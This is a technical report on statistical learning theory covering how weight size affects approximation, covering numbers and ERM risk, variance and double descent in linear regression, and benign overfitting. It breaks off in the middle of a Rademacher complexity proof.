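The error depends on the square of the width but only on the logarithm of the weight magnitude, so a narrower network needs much larger weights to reach the same error. Ignoring constants, a network of width 100 with weights up to 1 has the same error as one of width 50 with weights up to 40 million, or one of width 10 with weights up to 10²⁴². If width and depth are fixed, ln B must grow like ε^(−d/α). For two inputs, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, ln B is about 10,000, so the largest weight has more than 4,000 decimal digits.

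A second formula from Li and colleagues explains these numbers. If each weight has b binary digits, the smallest error is of order [W²b]^(−α/d). A network of fixed depth has on the order of W² weights, so W²b is the total number of bits, up to a constant. With this activation, the order of the error depends on the total number of bits, not on whether the network has many short weights or a few long ones. Even weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1 are enough if the network is wide. In ReLU networks, longer weights can't always be traded for more weights. Li and colleagues cite a result for one input showing that extra digits stop improving the order of the error once b is well above ln W.

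### How many bits a small network needs

*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that, for d inputs with d at least 2, a network with d + 1 hidden units can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. It also proves that no feedforward network with fewer hidden units can do so.

Their network has d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The first layer rounds each coordinate down to a grid, and the weights into the second layer combine the results into a cell number. The last unit outputs the height for that cell. Its activation is a step function that lists the digits of every whole number, with each digit taking up an interval of length 1. Suppose, in decimal notation, that four cells should have the heights 3, 1, 4 and 1. The activation takes these four values in a row somewhere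 on the number line. A large bias moves the last unit's input to the start of this stretch, and the cell number moves it along to the correct digit.

Fewer units cannot work. If the first layer has fewer than d units, the input can change in some direction without affecting any of them, so the network gives the same output for different inputs. If instead all d units are in a single hidden layer, the output is a sum of d functions that each vary in only one direction, and such sums cannot approximate every continuous function.

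The number of bits in the weights can grow even when the number of units is fixed. Cheng and colleagues measure a network's bit complexity, which is the total binary length of its weights and biases. For functions with Hölder smoothness α, the metric entropy at distance ε is of order ε^(−d/α), so approximating all of them to within ε takes about 2^(ε^(−d/α)) different networks. Since k bits can specify at most about 2^k networks, k must grow at least like ε^(−d/α). This lower bound holds for every activation and every fixed architecture. One of the three-unit constructions achieves this order, with nearly all the bits in one integer.

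For d = 2, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10,000 bits, but it leaves out a large constant. Cheng and colleagues built the network for the function ½ sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂), and the integer had 378,992 bits for ε = 1/64 and 1,508,426 bits for ε = 1/128. The length roughly quadruples when ε halves, which is consistent with the formula. At ε = 1/64, the grid has 163,216 cells, and each takes about 2.3 bits to record how its height differs from that of a neighbouring cell. The same calculation for ε = 0.01 gives about 920,000 bits. This function's own formula is a much shorter description of it, but the construction has to work for every function that is no steeper.

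A weight can also store these bits in many digits after the decimal point, without being large. But if the activation is continuous with a bounded slope, digits far after the point barely affect the output, so Li and colleagues could prove that the weights themselves must be large. *NeuronSeek* (Pei, Liao and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the number and the size of the parameters fixed by changing how each unit combines its inputs and repeating one block of the network a variable number of times. If only the number of repetitions differs from one function to another, the counting argument applies to that number instead, which must take about 2^(ε^(−d/α)) different values.

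A network with few parameters can therefore contain a lot of information. For two inputs, the network of Cheng and colleagues has nine parameters, but its 920,000 bits would fill about 29,000 ordinary 32-bit weights. At 32 bits per parameter, it could hold only 288 bits.

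## Why do very large weights inflate the variance of empirical risk minimisation?

Raising the limit B on a network's weights gives ERM more functions to choose from, and some of the new functions match the noise in the training labels. Ou and Bölcskei derived an upper bound on the error of ERM that grows with B for this reason. The growth is logarithmic, so the bound still shrinks as examples are added unless B is exponentially large in the number of examples. For ReLU networks, the growth also has a ceiling if the outputs are kept within a fixed range.

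### The risk bound

Suppose each label is g(x) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance v, where g is the unknown target function. The error of the fitted function f̂ is the average of (f̂(x) − g(x))² over new inputs. Under squared loss, this is the test error minus the noise, so it equals the approximation error plus the estimation error. Its expected value also equals the squared bias plus the variance, so any upper bound on it is an upper bound on the variance too. Ou and Bölcskei prove that

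expected error ≤ C (1 + v + H²) (ε² + (log N + 1)/n)

- ε measures how close the class comes to the target. Some function in the class must be within ε of g in root mean square, and ε must be below 1/2. The theorem also allows for imperfect training, as long as the training error of f̂ is within ε² of the minimum.
- N is the covering number of the class at distance ε², where the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any input.
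- H is the largest absolute value that g or any function in the class takes.
- C is a constant. The proof gives 1,200.

Raising B can lower ε, but it can also raise N and H.

### How capacity turns into error

The proof starts from the definition of ERM. Let h be the function in the class closest to g. The training error of f̂ is no higher than that of h. Writing each label as g(x) plus noise and expanding the squares gives

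average of (f̂ − g)² ≤ average of (h − g)² + 2 × average of noise × (f̂ − h)

where all the averages are over the n training points. So f̂ can be further from g than h is only to the extent that its deviation from h lines up with the noise. In expectation, g can replace h in the last term, because the noise averages to zero against any function fixed in advance.

The next step bounds how closely any function in the class can match the noise. To measure the match, the proof multiplies the function's deviation from g at each of the n points by the noise there, adds the products, and divides by the length of the vector of deviations. For a function fixed in advance, the square of this number has expected value v. But ERM chooses its function after the noise has entered the labels, so the bound must cover the best match in the whole class. The proof replaces the class with the N functions of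 the covering, and the largest square among them has expected value at most v(10 log N + 2).

Call this squared match m and the error at the training points E. The first inequality then has the form

E ≤ ε² + 2√(E · m/n)

which forces E to be at most of order ε² + m/n. This is why log N is divided by n here, while the earlier bounds for classifiers contained a square root. Replacing f̂ by the nearest function in the covering adds an error proportional to the covering distance, so the proof uses the distance ε² to keep this error no larger than the approximation error.

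The last step extends the result from the training points to new inputs and adds a term of order H² (log N)/n. The factor H² arises because a function may be very wrong on a small set of inputs that contains no training points. Most of these techniques come from *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017), whose bound also depends on the square of the largest output.

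### Counting networks by rounding their weights

We can find how N depends on B by rounding the weights and counting the networks that remain. Larger weights need finer rounding because they amplify the rounding errors in other layers. For example, a network with three layers of one unit each, positive weights and no biases has output w₃w₂w₁x. If all three weights equal B, adding 0.001 to each changes the output at x = 1 by about 3B² × 0.001, which is 0.003 for B = 1 and 30 for B = 100.

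In general, take two ReLU networks with the same layout, whose weights and biases differ by at most η. For inputs between 0 and 1, Ou and Bölcskei show that the outputs differ by at most

L (W + 1)^L B^(L−1) η

The exponent of B is L − 1 because the weights of the other L − 1 layers can all amplify an error in one layer. The factor W + 1 is the number of incoming connections of a unit plus its bias, and the factor L comes from adding up the errors from all the layers.

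Let e be the covering distance, which is ε² in the risk bound. The count below uses base-2 logarithms and holds for B ≥ 1 and e < 1/2.

1. Round every weight and bias to a multiple of 2^(−b), with b just large enough that no output changes by more than e. This takes b = log(L(W + 1)^L B^(L−1)/e), rounded up to a whole number.
2. Between −B and B there are at most 2B · 2^b + 1 such multiples.
3. The number of rounded networks is at most the number of multiples raised to the power 5W²L. This includes every layout up to width W and depth L.

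Every network in the class is within e of one of the rounded networks, so the rounded networks form a covering. Simplifying the count gives

log N ≤ 30 W²L [L log((W + 1)B) + log(1/e)]

The factor W²L is roughly the number of weights, and the bracket is roughly the number of bits needed for each weight. Doubling B adds L bits to every weight, one because the range is twice as wide and L − 1 because the grid has to be finer.

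For a network with W = 10 and L = 5 and a distance of e = 10^(−4), the formula without the constant 30 is

500 × [5 log(11B) + 13.3]

The table shows the result for several values of B, with n = 100,000 examples.

| Weight limit B | Bits per weight | log N | (log N)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 15,300 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 40,200 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 130 | 65,100 | 0.65 |
| 2^100,000 | 500,031 | 250 million | 2,500 |

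The rounded weights need 33 binary digits after the point when B = 1 and 113 when B = 1,000,000. The weights are a million times larger in the second case, but the entropy is only about four times larger.

For large samples, the effect of B depends on how fast it grows with n. If B grows like a power of n, then log B grows like log n, and (log N)/n still goes to zero at a fixed distance e. With n and B both equal to a billion, for example, the ratio is about 0.00009. If B = 2^n, the entropy is 2,500n + 15,300, so the ratio never falls below 2,500, however much data there is. Schmidt-Hieber points out that theoretical results before 2017 often let the weights tend to infinity as the sample grew. Under this bound, doing so adds only a logarithmic factor if the growth is polynomial.

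The bound indicates how the error scales, but not how large it is. With B = 1, a million examples, no noise and H = 1, the bound is above 36 even without the factor of 30, although two functions with values between −1 and 1 can't have a mean squared difference above 4.

Sparsity and limited precision both reduce the effect of B. When at most s weights and biases are non-zero, Ou and Bölcskei can replace W²L in the bound with s if s is smaller. With s = 100 in the example, doubling B adds 500 to the entropy instead of 2,500. With 32-bit weights and a fixed layout, log N cannot exceed 32 × 550 = 17,600 whatever the limit on the weights, because the example network has at most 550 weights and biases. The largest standard 32-bit floating-point number is about 2^128, so 32-bit weights cannot reach size 2^n when n is above 128.

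### Why a cleverer covering would not help

Rounding every weight separately might be wasteful, since many different sets of weights give the same function. Ou and Bölcskei rule out any large saving by proving a lower bound on log N of the same order, for networks with W and L of at least 60. The proof constructs a large set of functions that are all far apart:

1. Half of the layers, with weights of at most 1, can produce any zigzag line with about W²L evenly spaced corners, as long as the heights of the corners stay below a very small limit.
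2. The other half of the layers, with weights up to B, multiply this output by WB raised to a power proportional to L.
3. After this scaling, each corner has a large range of possible heights. The number of heights that the distance e can tell apart is roughly the range divided by e, and the choice at each corner is independent of the others.

The logarithm of the number of zigzags is therefore of order W²L [L log(WB) + log(1/e)], as in the upper bound. This holds for both the average and the largest difference between functions.

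The constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 10^(−8) in the lower one, so the two bounds differ by a factor of almost 3 billion. The result establishes how the entropy scales with B, W, L and e, but determines its numerical value only to within that factor.

In this construction, allowing larger weights adds functions with taller zigzags. Most of these functions have enormous outputs, so they are useless when the target lies between −1 and 1.

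### Large outputs and truncation

Very large outputs also increase the risk bound directly, through the factor H². If a chain has one unit per layer and every weight equals B, its output at x = 1 is B^L, so H² is at least B^(2L). With five layers and B = 1,000,000, this is 10^60, so the fourfold rise in log N is negligible by comparison.

For example, suppose the target is zero everywhere, there is no noise, and 100 training inputs lie 0.01 apart between 0 and 1. Three ReLU units in one hidden layer can produce a triangular spike that fits between two neighbouring training inputs and is zero elsewhere. If no weight exceeds B, the spike can be up to B²/400 high.

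- For B = 1, its height is at most 0.0025 and its mean squared error at most 0.00000002.
- For B = 1,000, its height can reach 2,500, and its mean squared error is then about 20,800.

The spike has zero training error in both cases, so it is an ERM solution, and a theorem about every ERM solution has to cover it.

Truncation removes this problem. It replaces every output above 1 by 1 and every output below −1 by −1. If the target lies between −1 and 1, this never moves an output further from the target. The error of the truncated spike is below 0.01, however tall the spike was. A ReLU network can do the truncation itself with two more units:

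−1 + max(z + 1, 0) − max(z − 1, 0)

where z is the original output. With truncated outputs, H is at most 1. Truncation also never increases the difference between two functions, so a covering of the original networks becomes a covering of the truncated ones. The earlier bound on log N still applies, and B now enters the risk bound only through its logarithm.

### The ceiling for ReLU networks

The distance measure determines whether the entropy keeps growing with B after truncation. One example is a set of near-steps with slope S and different cut-offs, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

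If distance means the largest difference at any input, two near-steps are within 0.1 of each other only if their cut-offs are within 0.1/S. Covering all the near-steps then takes about 5S functions, which is 5,000 for a slope of 1,000 and 5 million for a slope of a million. If distance means the root-mean-square difference, two near-steps are within 0.1 of each other whenever their cut-offs are within 0.01, so 50 functions are enough for any slope. Larger weights allow steeper near-steps, and those with close cut-offs can differ a lot at some inputs but differ very little on average.

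Ou and Bölcskei prove that the same is true of whole networks. For truncated ReLU networks with unlimited weights and root-mean-square distance,

log N ≤ C′ W²L² log(WL) log(1/e)

where C′ is another constant. B does not appear, and the bound holds for every distribution of the inputs. Without truncation the covering number would be infinite, because the class would contain cx for every number c.

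The proof relies on the VC bound for ReLU networks, which does not depend on the size of the weights. The pseudodimension extends the VC dimension to functions with real-valued outputs. It is the largest number of points, each with its own level, for which functions in the class can lie above or below the levels in every combination. For these networks it is of order W²L² log(WL), even with the two extra layers for truncation. A theorem by Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin then bounds the covering number of any class with outputs between −1 and 1. At most (2/e)^(kD) functions are needed to cover the class to within e, where k is a constant and D is the fat-shattering dimension, which is a stricter version of the pseudodimension and so never exceeds it.

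Without the constants, this ceiling is about 187,500 for W = 10, L = 5 and e = 10^(−4), and the earlier formula reaches it when B is about 5 × 10^20. Above that value of B, the bound that does not depend on the weights is smaller. The true crossing point depends on the constants and could be very different.

The risk bound at the start uses a covering number that measures distance by the largest difference at any input. With unlimited weights, this covering number is infinite even after truncation, as the near-steps show. The ceiling therefore cannot be used directly in that bound, and a proof that ERM works with unlimited weights needs a different one.

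### Regression with unlimited weights

Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, provide such a proof. They apply ERM to fully connected ReLU networks with no limit on the weights, and truncate the fitted function afterwards at a multiple of log n. They measure the distance between two functions by their average absolute difference at the n sample points. The expected error is then at most of order

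(log n)² (log N + 1)/n + approximation error

with a covering distance of order 1/(n log n). The VC bound gives a limit on log N of order L²W² log(LW²) log n, which again does not contain B.

The resulting rate depends on the target. Let s be its smoothness, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has, and k the number of its inputs. The error falls at least as fast as

(log n)^6 n^(−2s/(2s+k))

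up to a constant. No method can improve on the power of n for all such targets. If the target is built up from simpler functions, k is the number of inputs of the hardest component and not of the whole function. Take a target with 100 inputs and smoothness 2. In general the exponent of n is −4/104, or about −0.04, and the error hardly falls. If every component has smoothness 2 and at most two inputs, the exponent is −4/6.

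The result holds for wide networks whose depth grows like log n, and for networks of fixed width whose depth grows faster. In both cases the bound goes to zero even though the ERM solution may have weights of any size, so unlimited weights do not necessarily ruin ERM.

The logarithmic factor is large, however. For s = k = 1, (log n)^6 n^(−2/3) with natural logarithms stays above 1 until n is about 25 trillion, even if the constant is 1. Ou and Bölcskei remove the factor for functions of one variable with slope at most 1, using networks whose weights are at most 1. Both results are upper bounds with different proofs, so comparing them doesn't show that large weights increase the risk by a factor of (log n)^6. For the wide networks, two of the six logarithms come from the risk bound for truncated outputs, two from the square of the depth, and two from the rest of the covering bound.

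### When the variance itself grows

A bound can grow with B while the variance stays the same. If every parameter except the output bias is fixed at zero, the class consists of the constants between −B and B. ERM chooses the mean of the labels whenever that mean lies in this range. If the target is zero, the noise has variance 1 and n = 100, the variance of ERM is 0.01 for both B = 1 and B = 1,000,000. Yet H² rises from 1 to 10^12, and the risk bound rises with it. Even after truncation, raising the weight limit changes the ERM solution only if the lower limit excluded a better fit to the training data.

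The spike between two training inputs is a less clear example of large weights inflating variance, because the zero function is also an ERM solution there and has no variance. Raising B increases the error of the worst ERM solution, but the variance depends on which solution the training algorithm finds.

The lower bound on log N does not settle the matter either, because it shows that the class is rich and not that ERM chooses badly from it. Lower bounds on the error itself depend on the set of possible targets. Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron showed that the best achievable worst-case error is of order κ², where κ solves

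κ² = (log M)/n

and M is the largest number of possible targets that are all more than κ apart. For functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 1, log M is of order 1/κ, so κ² is of order n^(−2/3). An engineer who raises B changes the networks and leaves this set of targets as it was. To find out whether the variance really grows, one has to calculate it for a particular model, which is possible exactly in cases such as linear regression.

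With sine units, the covering number itself can grow without limit as larger weights are allowed. The functions sin(πx), sin(2πx), sin(3πx) and so on lie between −1 and 1, so truncation does not affect them. On the interval from 0 to 1, any two of them are exactly 1 apart in root mean square, so for e below 1/2, each needs its own function in the covering. If the frequency w in sin(wx) can be as large as T, the covering number is at least 318 for T = 1,000 and at least 318,309 for T = 1,000,000. The argument that bounded the covering number for ReLU networks also fails for the superexpressive networks that Kratsios and colleagues studied, because these networks have infinite VC dimension.

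We can calculate the variance of ERM for these waves. Let the target be zero, let each label be +0.5 or −0.5 at random, and let the class contain sin(wx) for every real number w. Setting w = 0 matches the target exactly. But if the inputs are random and w has no limit, some wave passes arbitrarily close to all n labels. ERM chooses such a wave, and for all but the smallest samples its frequency is very high. The average square of a fast wave is about 1/2, so the error is about 0.5 however many examples there are. Reversing all the labels turns w into −w and reverses the prediction, so the average prediction over all samples is zero and the error is entirely variance.

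A limit on w prevents this. The probability that a given fast wave has a lower training error than the zero function is at most about e^(−n/4), or about 10^(−11) for n = 100. If w must lie between −1,000 and 1,000, there are far too few distinct waves for any fast one to be likely to beat the zero function, so ERM almost always chooses a slow wave close to zero. The limit on w has to grow exponentially with n before ERM is likely to fit the noise.

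## Do large weights and high variance occur together in models that can be solved exactly?

Linear regression is a neural network with one layer and no activation function, and it is simple enough to solve exactly. If the features are independent and all have variance 1, label noise increases the variance of the predictions and the expected squared length of the weight vector by the same amount. Large weights and high variance then occur together because the same noise produces both. With other features or other true weights, a model can have large weights and little variance.

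### Fewer features than examples

Suppose each input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian features, and each label is x·b plus independent noise with mean zero and variance s². Here b is the vector of true weights, and |b|² is its squared length. The n training inputs are the rows of an n-by-d matrix X. Least squares, which is ERM with squared loss, gives the weights b̂.

1. If d is at most n, the solution is b̂ = b + δ, where δ = (XᵀX)^(−1)Xᵀε and ε is the list of the n noise values.
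2. At a new input x, the prediction is off by x·δ. The features are independent with variance 1, so the average of (x·δ)² over new inputs is |δ|².
3. The noise averages to zero, and so does δ. Least squares therefore has no bias, and its variance is the expected value of |δ|². For a given X, this is s² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)^(−1).
4. The j-th diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of column j that is perpendicular to all the other columns. This squared length is a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard Gaussians, and its reciprocal has mean 1/(n − d − 1) if d is below n − 1.

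There are d diagonal entries, so

variance = s² d/(n − d − 1)

The squared length of the fitted weights is |b|² + 2b·δ + |δ|². The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

expected |b̂|² = |b|² + s² d/(n − d − 1)

The noise therefore adds exactly the variance to the expected squared norm.

### More features than examples

When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them. Gradient descent finds this solution if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*).

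The solution is b̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)^(−1)y, where y is the list of labels. It has a part that comes from b and a part that comes from the noise. The first part is the projection of b onto the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. This space points in a random direction, so on average it contains a share n/d of |b|². The model loses the rest, which is its squared bias. For the noise part, the earlier calculation applies with n and d exchanged, provided that d is above n + 1:

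- squared bias = |b|² (1 − n/d)
- variance = s² n/(d − n − 1)
- expected |b̂|² = |b|² n/d + s² n/(d − n − 1)

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves the corresponding formula for the total error at every n and d. The split into bias and variance here holds the training inputs fixed and averages only over the noise. If each training sample also has new inputs, as in the definition of variance at the start of this report, |b|² (n/d)(1 − n/d) moves from the bias to the variance.

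The table gives the results for n = 100 and s² = |b|² = 1.

| Features d | Variance from noise | Squared bias | Expected squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 99 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 101 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

For d = 99, 100 and 101, the expected variance and expected squared norm are both infinite, although any single training sample gives finite weights. With 1,000 features the variance is low, but the model's error above the noise is 1.01, slightly worse than the 1 from predicting zero everywhere.

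### Why fitting noise takes large weights

A case with two examples and two features shows what happens at the interpolation threshold. The inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the true weights are zero, and noise makes the labels 0.5 and −0.5. A difference of 0.1 in the second feature has to change the output by −1, so the only exact fit has weights 10.5 and −10. At the new input (1, −1), this fit predicts 20.5, but the correct answer is 0.

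Adding a third feature that equals 1 for the first example and −1 for the second changes the minimum-norm solution to about (0.01, −0.01, 0.50), because the new feature easily separates the two examples. Adding a feature never increases the smallest norm needed to fit a given set of labels, since the old solution still works if the new feature has weight zero.

The singular values of X express the same idea for larger problems. Each singular value σ has a direction in weight space, and moving the weights by 1 in that direction changes the n training outputs by a vector of length σ. The weights must therefore move by 1/σ to fit a noise component of size 1. Over all directions with non-zero σ, the noise adds s² Σ 1/σ² to the expected squared norm of the weights. A matrix with some very small singular values is poorly conditioned, meaning that the training inputs hardly vary in some directions.

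In large samples, the smallest non-zero singular value is close to the difference between √n and √d. For n = 100, this difference is 2.9 at d = 50, 0.5 at d = 90 and 4.1 at d = 200. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) relates the error of gradient descent to this singular value through the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' sample covariance matrix, which falls as d approaches n and rises again once d exceeds n.

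Variance does not peak at the training inputs. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) derives an average variance of s² d/n at these inputs for d below n. At d = 98 this is 0.98, compared with 98 at new inputs. The largest errors in the weights lie in directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, so these errors barely change the model's outputs at those inputs. New inputs vary as much in those directions as in any other, so the same errors change the outputs there much more.

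### How a ridge penalty trades variance for bias

Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard described in 1970, minimises the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the squared length of the weights. (Weight decay applies a similar penalty to deep networks.) In a direction with singular value σ, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by

σ²/(σ² + λ)

With λ = 1, the penalty removes 99% of the weight in a direction with σ = 0.1, but only 1% in a direction with σ = 10. If s² = 1, the first direction then contributes 0.0098 to the variance instead of 100. The penalty also shrinks the true weight in that direction by 99%, which introduces bias.

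*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best penalty for independent features of variance 1 as λ = d s²/|b|², which is 100 when n = d = 100 and s² = |b|² = 1. At that penalty, the paper's large-sample formulas give a squared bias of 0.45 and a variance of 0.17, while the expected variance without a penalty is infinite.

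With the best penalty, the relation between weight size and error is reversed. Wang and colleagues show that

error above the noise = |b|² − squared weight norm

In the example, the squared norm is 0.38 and the error is 0.62. More data allows weaker shrinkage relative to the signal, so the fitted weights grow towards b while the error falls.

For these features, Hastie and colleagues found that ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower error than the minimum-norm interpolator at every noise level and every ratio of d to n. In large samples, cross-validation finds the best penalty by testing each one on examples left out of the fit. Ridge regression's advantage does not extend to all data. If many features are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables that determine the label, and there are far more features than examples, the best penalty can approach zero.

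### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, gave the name double descent to the way test error changes as the number of parameters grows. The error first falls and then rises, as in the classical trade-off, peaks at the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The peak was already known, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989 onwards.

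The table above contains the peak and the second descent, but no first descent, because the least-squares models there have no bias to lose. The full curve appears when the target depends on more features than the model uses. In one example from Belkin, Hsu and Xu, there are 40 training examples and 100 features, with |b|² = 1 and s² = 0.04. Suppose the squared true weight of feature j is proportional to 1/j², and the model adds the features in this order. Their formula gives the following test errors, including the noise:

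| Features used | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 0.12 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 53 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The lowest error comes from a small model with 14 features. If the model instead adds the features in random order, the error rises from 1.04 to the peak without falling first, and its lowest value is 0.67, at 100 features. A second descent therefore does not determine which side of the threshold has the lower error. Noise also affects which model size is best. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) derives the error for a model built from randomly chosen waves, and this error also becomes infinite at the threshold. By the paper's formulas, if the total noise is larger than the signal, the error is lowest with no waves at all.

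Belkin, Hsu and colleagues also measured weight norms on real data. They trained two-layer networks with random, fixed first-layer weights on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error and the norm of the trained weights both peaked at 10,000 hidden units and fell beyond that. In a smaller demonstration with ten data points, the norm (scaled for the number of units) was about 695 with 40 random ReLU units and about 159 with 4,000, and the function learned with 4,000 units was visibly smoother.

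They found a similar error curve when they trained both layers of a network on 4,000 MNIST images. The error peaked near 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), where the number of parameters equals the number of images times the number of classes. They plotted the weight norms only for the networks with a fixed first layer, so this experiment does not show whether the norm peaks when both layers are trained.

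The peak is easy to miss in practice because it occupies a narrow range of model sizes, and because engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving, which limits how closely the network fits the noise. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a peak for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 but none for a fully connected network on MNIST, where test accuracy rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% for the largest model. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. They attribute this to the regularisation in ordinary training, and argue that the parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity.

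### Plotting the error against the norm

Wang and colleagues asked how double descent changes when test error is plotted against the norm of the fitted weights instead of their number. They studied linear regression and random-feature regression, which trains only the last layer of a two-layer network. For both, they derived formulas that approximate the norm and the test error in large samples, and compared the formulas with simulations. One simulation used 100 examples with noise variance 0.01 and a growing number of random features.

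As the number of features grows, the norm rises until the threshold and then falls. The plot of error against norm therefore moves right up to the threshold, then back left along a second branch. In the random-feature simulation, the error on the first branch has the classical U shape, and on the second it falls almost in a straight line as the norm falls. When capacity is measured by the norm, there is no second descent with increasing capacity, because adding features beyond the threshold lowers the capacity.

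The norm alone does not determine the error, however, since two models on different branches can have the same norm. Wang and colleagues state that the model with more parameters than examples is consistently the better of the two. This is true of their random-feature results, but their own formula for linear regression with independent features of variance 1 implies the opposite. Take n = 100 and s² = |b|² = 1 again:

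| Features d | Squared norm | Error above the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 171 | 2.01 | 1.84 |

The larger model has lost 42% of the signal, and noise makes up a larger share of its weights. In random-feature regression, by contrast, extra features can also bring the model closer to the target.

Wang and colleagues compared this norm with the degrees of freedom, a count of effective parameters that depends on the inputs and the penalty but not on the labels. Double descent remained when they plotted the error against that count. They consider the norm more suitable because it also reflects the target function, but they do not claim that it is the best measure of capacity, and the two branches show that it is incomplete.

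### A common cause

In linear regression, noise and poor conditioning together produce both large weights and high variance. We can see this by changing one quantity at a time.

- Without noise, the variance in the table is zero at every d, and the squared norm never exceeds |b|², even next to the threshold.
- If |b|² rises from 1 to 10,000 at d = 50, the expected squared norm rises from 2 to about 10,001, but the variance stays at 1.02. These large weights are correct.
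- Recording a feature in kilometres instead of metres makes its least-squares weight 1,000 times larger and leaves every prediction unchanged.

The exact match between variance and added norm also depends on the scale of the features. Wang and colleagues show that for least squares with d below n, the variance equals the added squared norm times d/Σ(1/v), where the v are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. When the features are independent, these eigenvalues are the features' variances, so if every feature has variance 0.01, the variance of the predictions is one hundredth of the added squared norm.

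A ridge penalty still reduces the variance, because it makes the weights less sensitive to the noise. But large weights in a fitted model do not necessarily mean that its variance is high, since they may reflect a strong signal or the units of measurement.

### When fitting the noise is harmless

A model can also fit all the noise with large weights and still predict well. Suppose we have 100 examples, and each label is one feature times a true weight of 1, plus noise. The feature and the noise both have variance 1. Another 10,000 irrelevant features each have variance 0.0001.

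The minimum-norm interpolator fits every noisy label exactly, mostly through the weak, irrelevant features. Because these features are small, the fit needs large weights, with a squared norm of about 100. At a new input, the many small contributions mostly cancel, adding about 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the variance. The important feature adds about 0.01 more. Its weight shrinks by about 1%, as if under a ridge penalty equal to the total variance of the weak features, which is 1. The error above the noise is therefore only about 0.02, although the squared norm of the fitted weights is about 100 times that of the true weights.

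Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. They sort the directions of the input space by variance and separate k strong directions from the remaining weak ones. If the v are the variances of the weak directions, the effective number of weak directions is

R = (Σv)²/Σv²

This equals their actual number if they all have the same variance, and is smaller otherwise. Up to constant factors, the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator is then

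s² (k/n + n/R)

In the example, k = 1 and R = 10,000, so the formula gives 0.01 + 0.01. For the error to approach the noise level as n grows, k must become small compared with n, and R must become large compared with n. The total variance of all the features, divided by the variance of the strongest direction, must also become small compared with n, or the model loses too much of the signal.

The model with 1,000 equally strong features fails this last condition. Its variance is only 0.11, but its total feature variance is ten times n, and it loses 90% of the signal.

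These conditions are restrictive when there are infinitely many features and their distribution stays fixed. If the variance in the k-th direction falls like 1/(k^α (ln k)^β), the conditions hold only when α = 1 and β > 1. With finitely many features, adding a little independent variation to some of them is enough, as long as the number of these features grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

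*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by bounding the norm of the weights. Noise adds about s√(n/T) to the bound on the Euclidean norm, where T is the total variance of the weak directions. In the example this term is 10, which agrees with the squared norm of 100. The paper proves that the error can still approach the noise level, because a bound on the error can account for how little the weak features vary.

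### What carries over to deep networks

Among neural networks, the closest match to these exactly solvable models is a very wide network whose weights hardly change during training. The output of such a network is almost a linear function of the changes in its weights, so training resembles linear regression with a very large number of features. Gradient descent then approaches the solution that fits the training data exactly with the smallest change from the starting weights. The norm in this comparison therefore measures how far the weights have moved, not how large they are.

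Even for these networks, the theorem on benign overfitting does not apply directly, because Bartlett and colleagues assume that the features are linear combinations of independent variables, which is false for features that come from a network. Hastie and colleagues partly extended the result. They passed Gaussian inputs through a random first layer with a particular kind of non-linear activation, and showed that in the large-sample limit the minimum-norm interpolator has the same error as it does with independent Gaussian features.

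Most practical networks also learn their features, so the matrix that corresponds to X changes during training. Its singular values therefore depend on training as well as on the data and the number of parameters. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* conjectures that the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features in the intermediate layers still links model size to error, but warns that this eigenvalue may not always follow model size in neural networks.

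## How can a bound depend on the size of the weights and not on their number?

A model with a million weights can have less capacity than one with a hundred, if its weights are small enough. Norm-based bounds make this precise by limiting a norm of the weights but not their number. The proofs for deep networks build on the proof for linear predictors, which takes only a few lines.

### Linear predictors

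Suppose every input has length at most R, and the class contains all linear functions w·x whose weight vector w has length at most M. On a sample of n inputs, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most MR/√n, regardless of the number of features d. Sutherland (2025) gives the standard proof in *Rademacher Complexity*.

1. The total score of w on the sample is Σ s_i (w·x_i). This equals w·v, where v = Σ s_i x_i.
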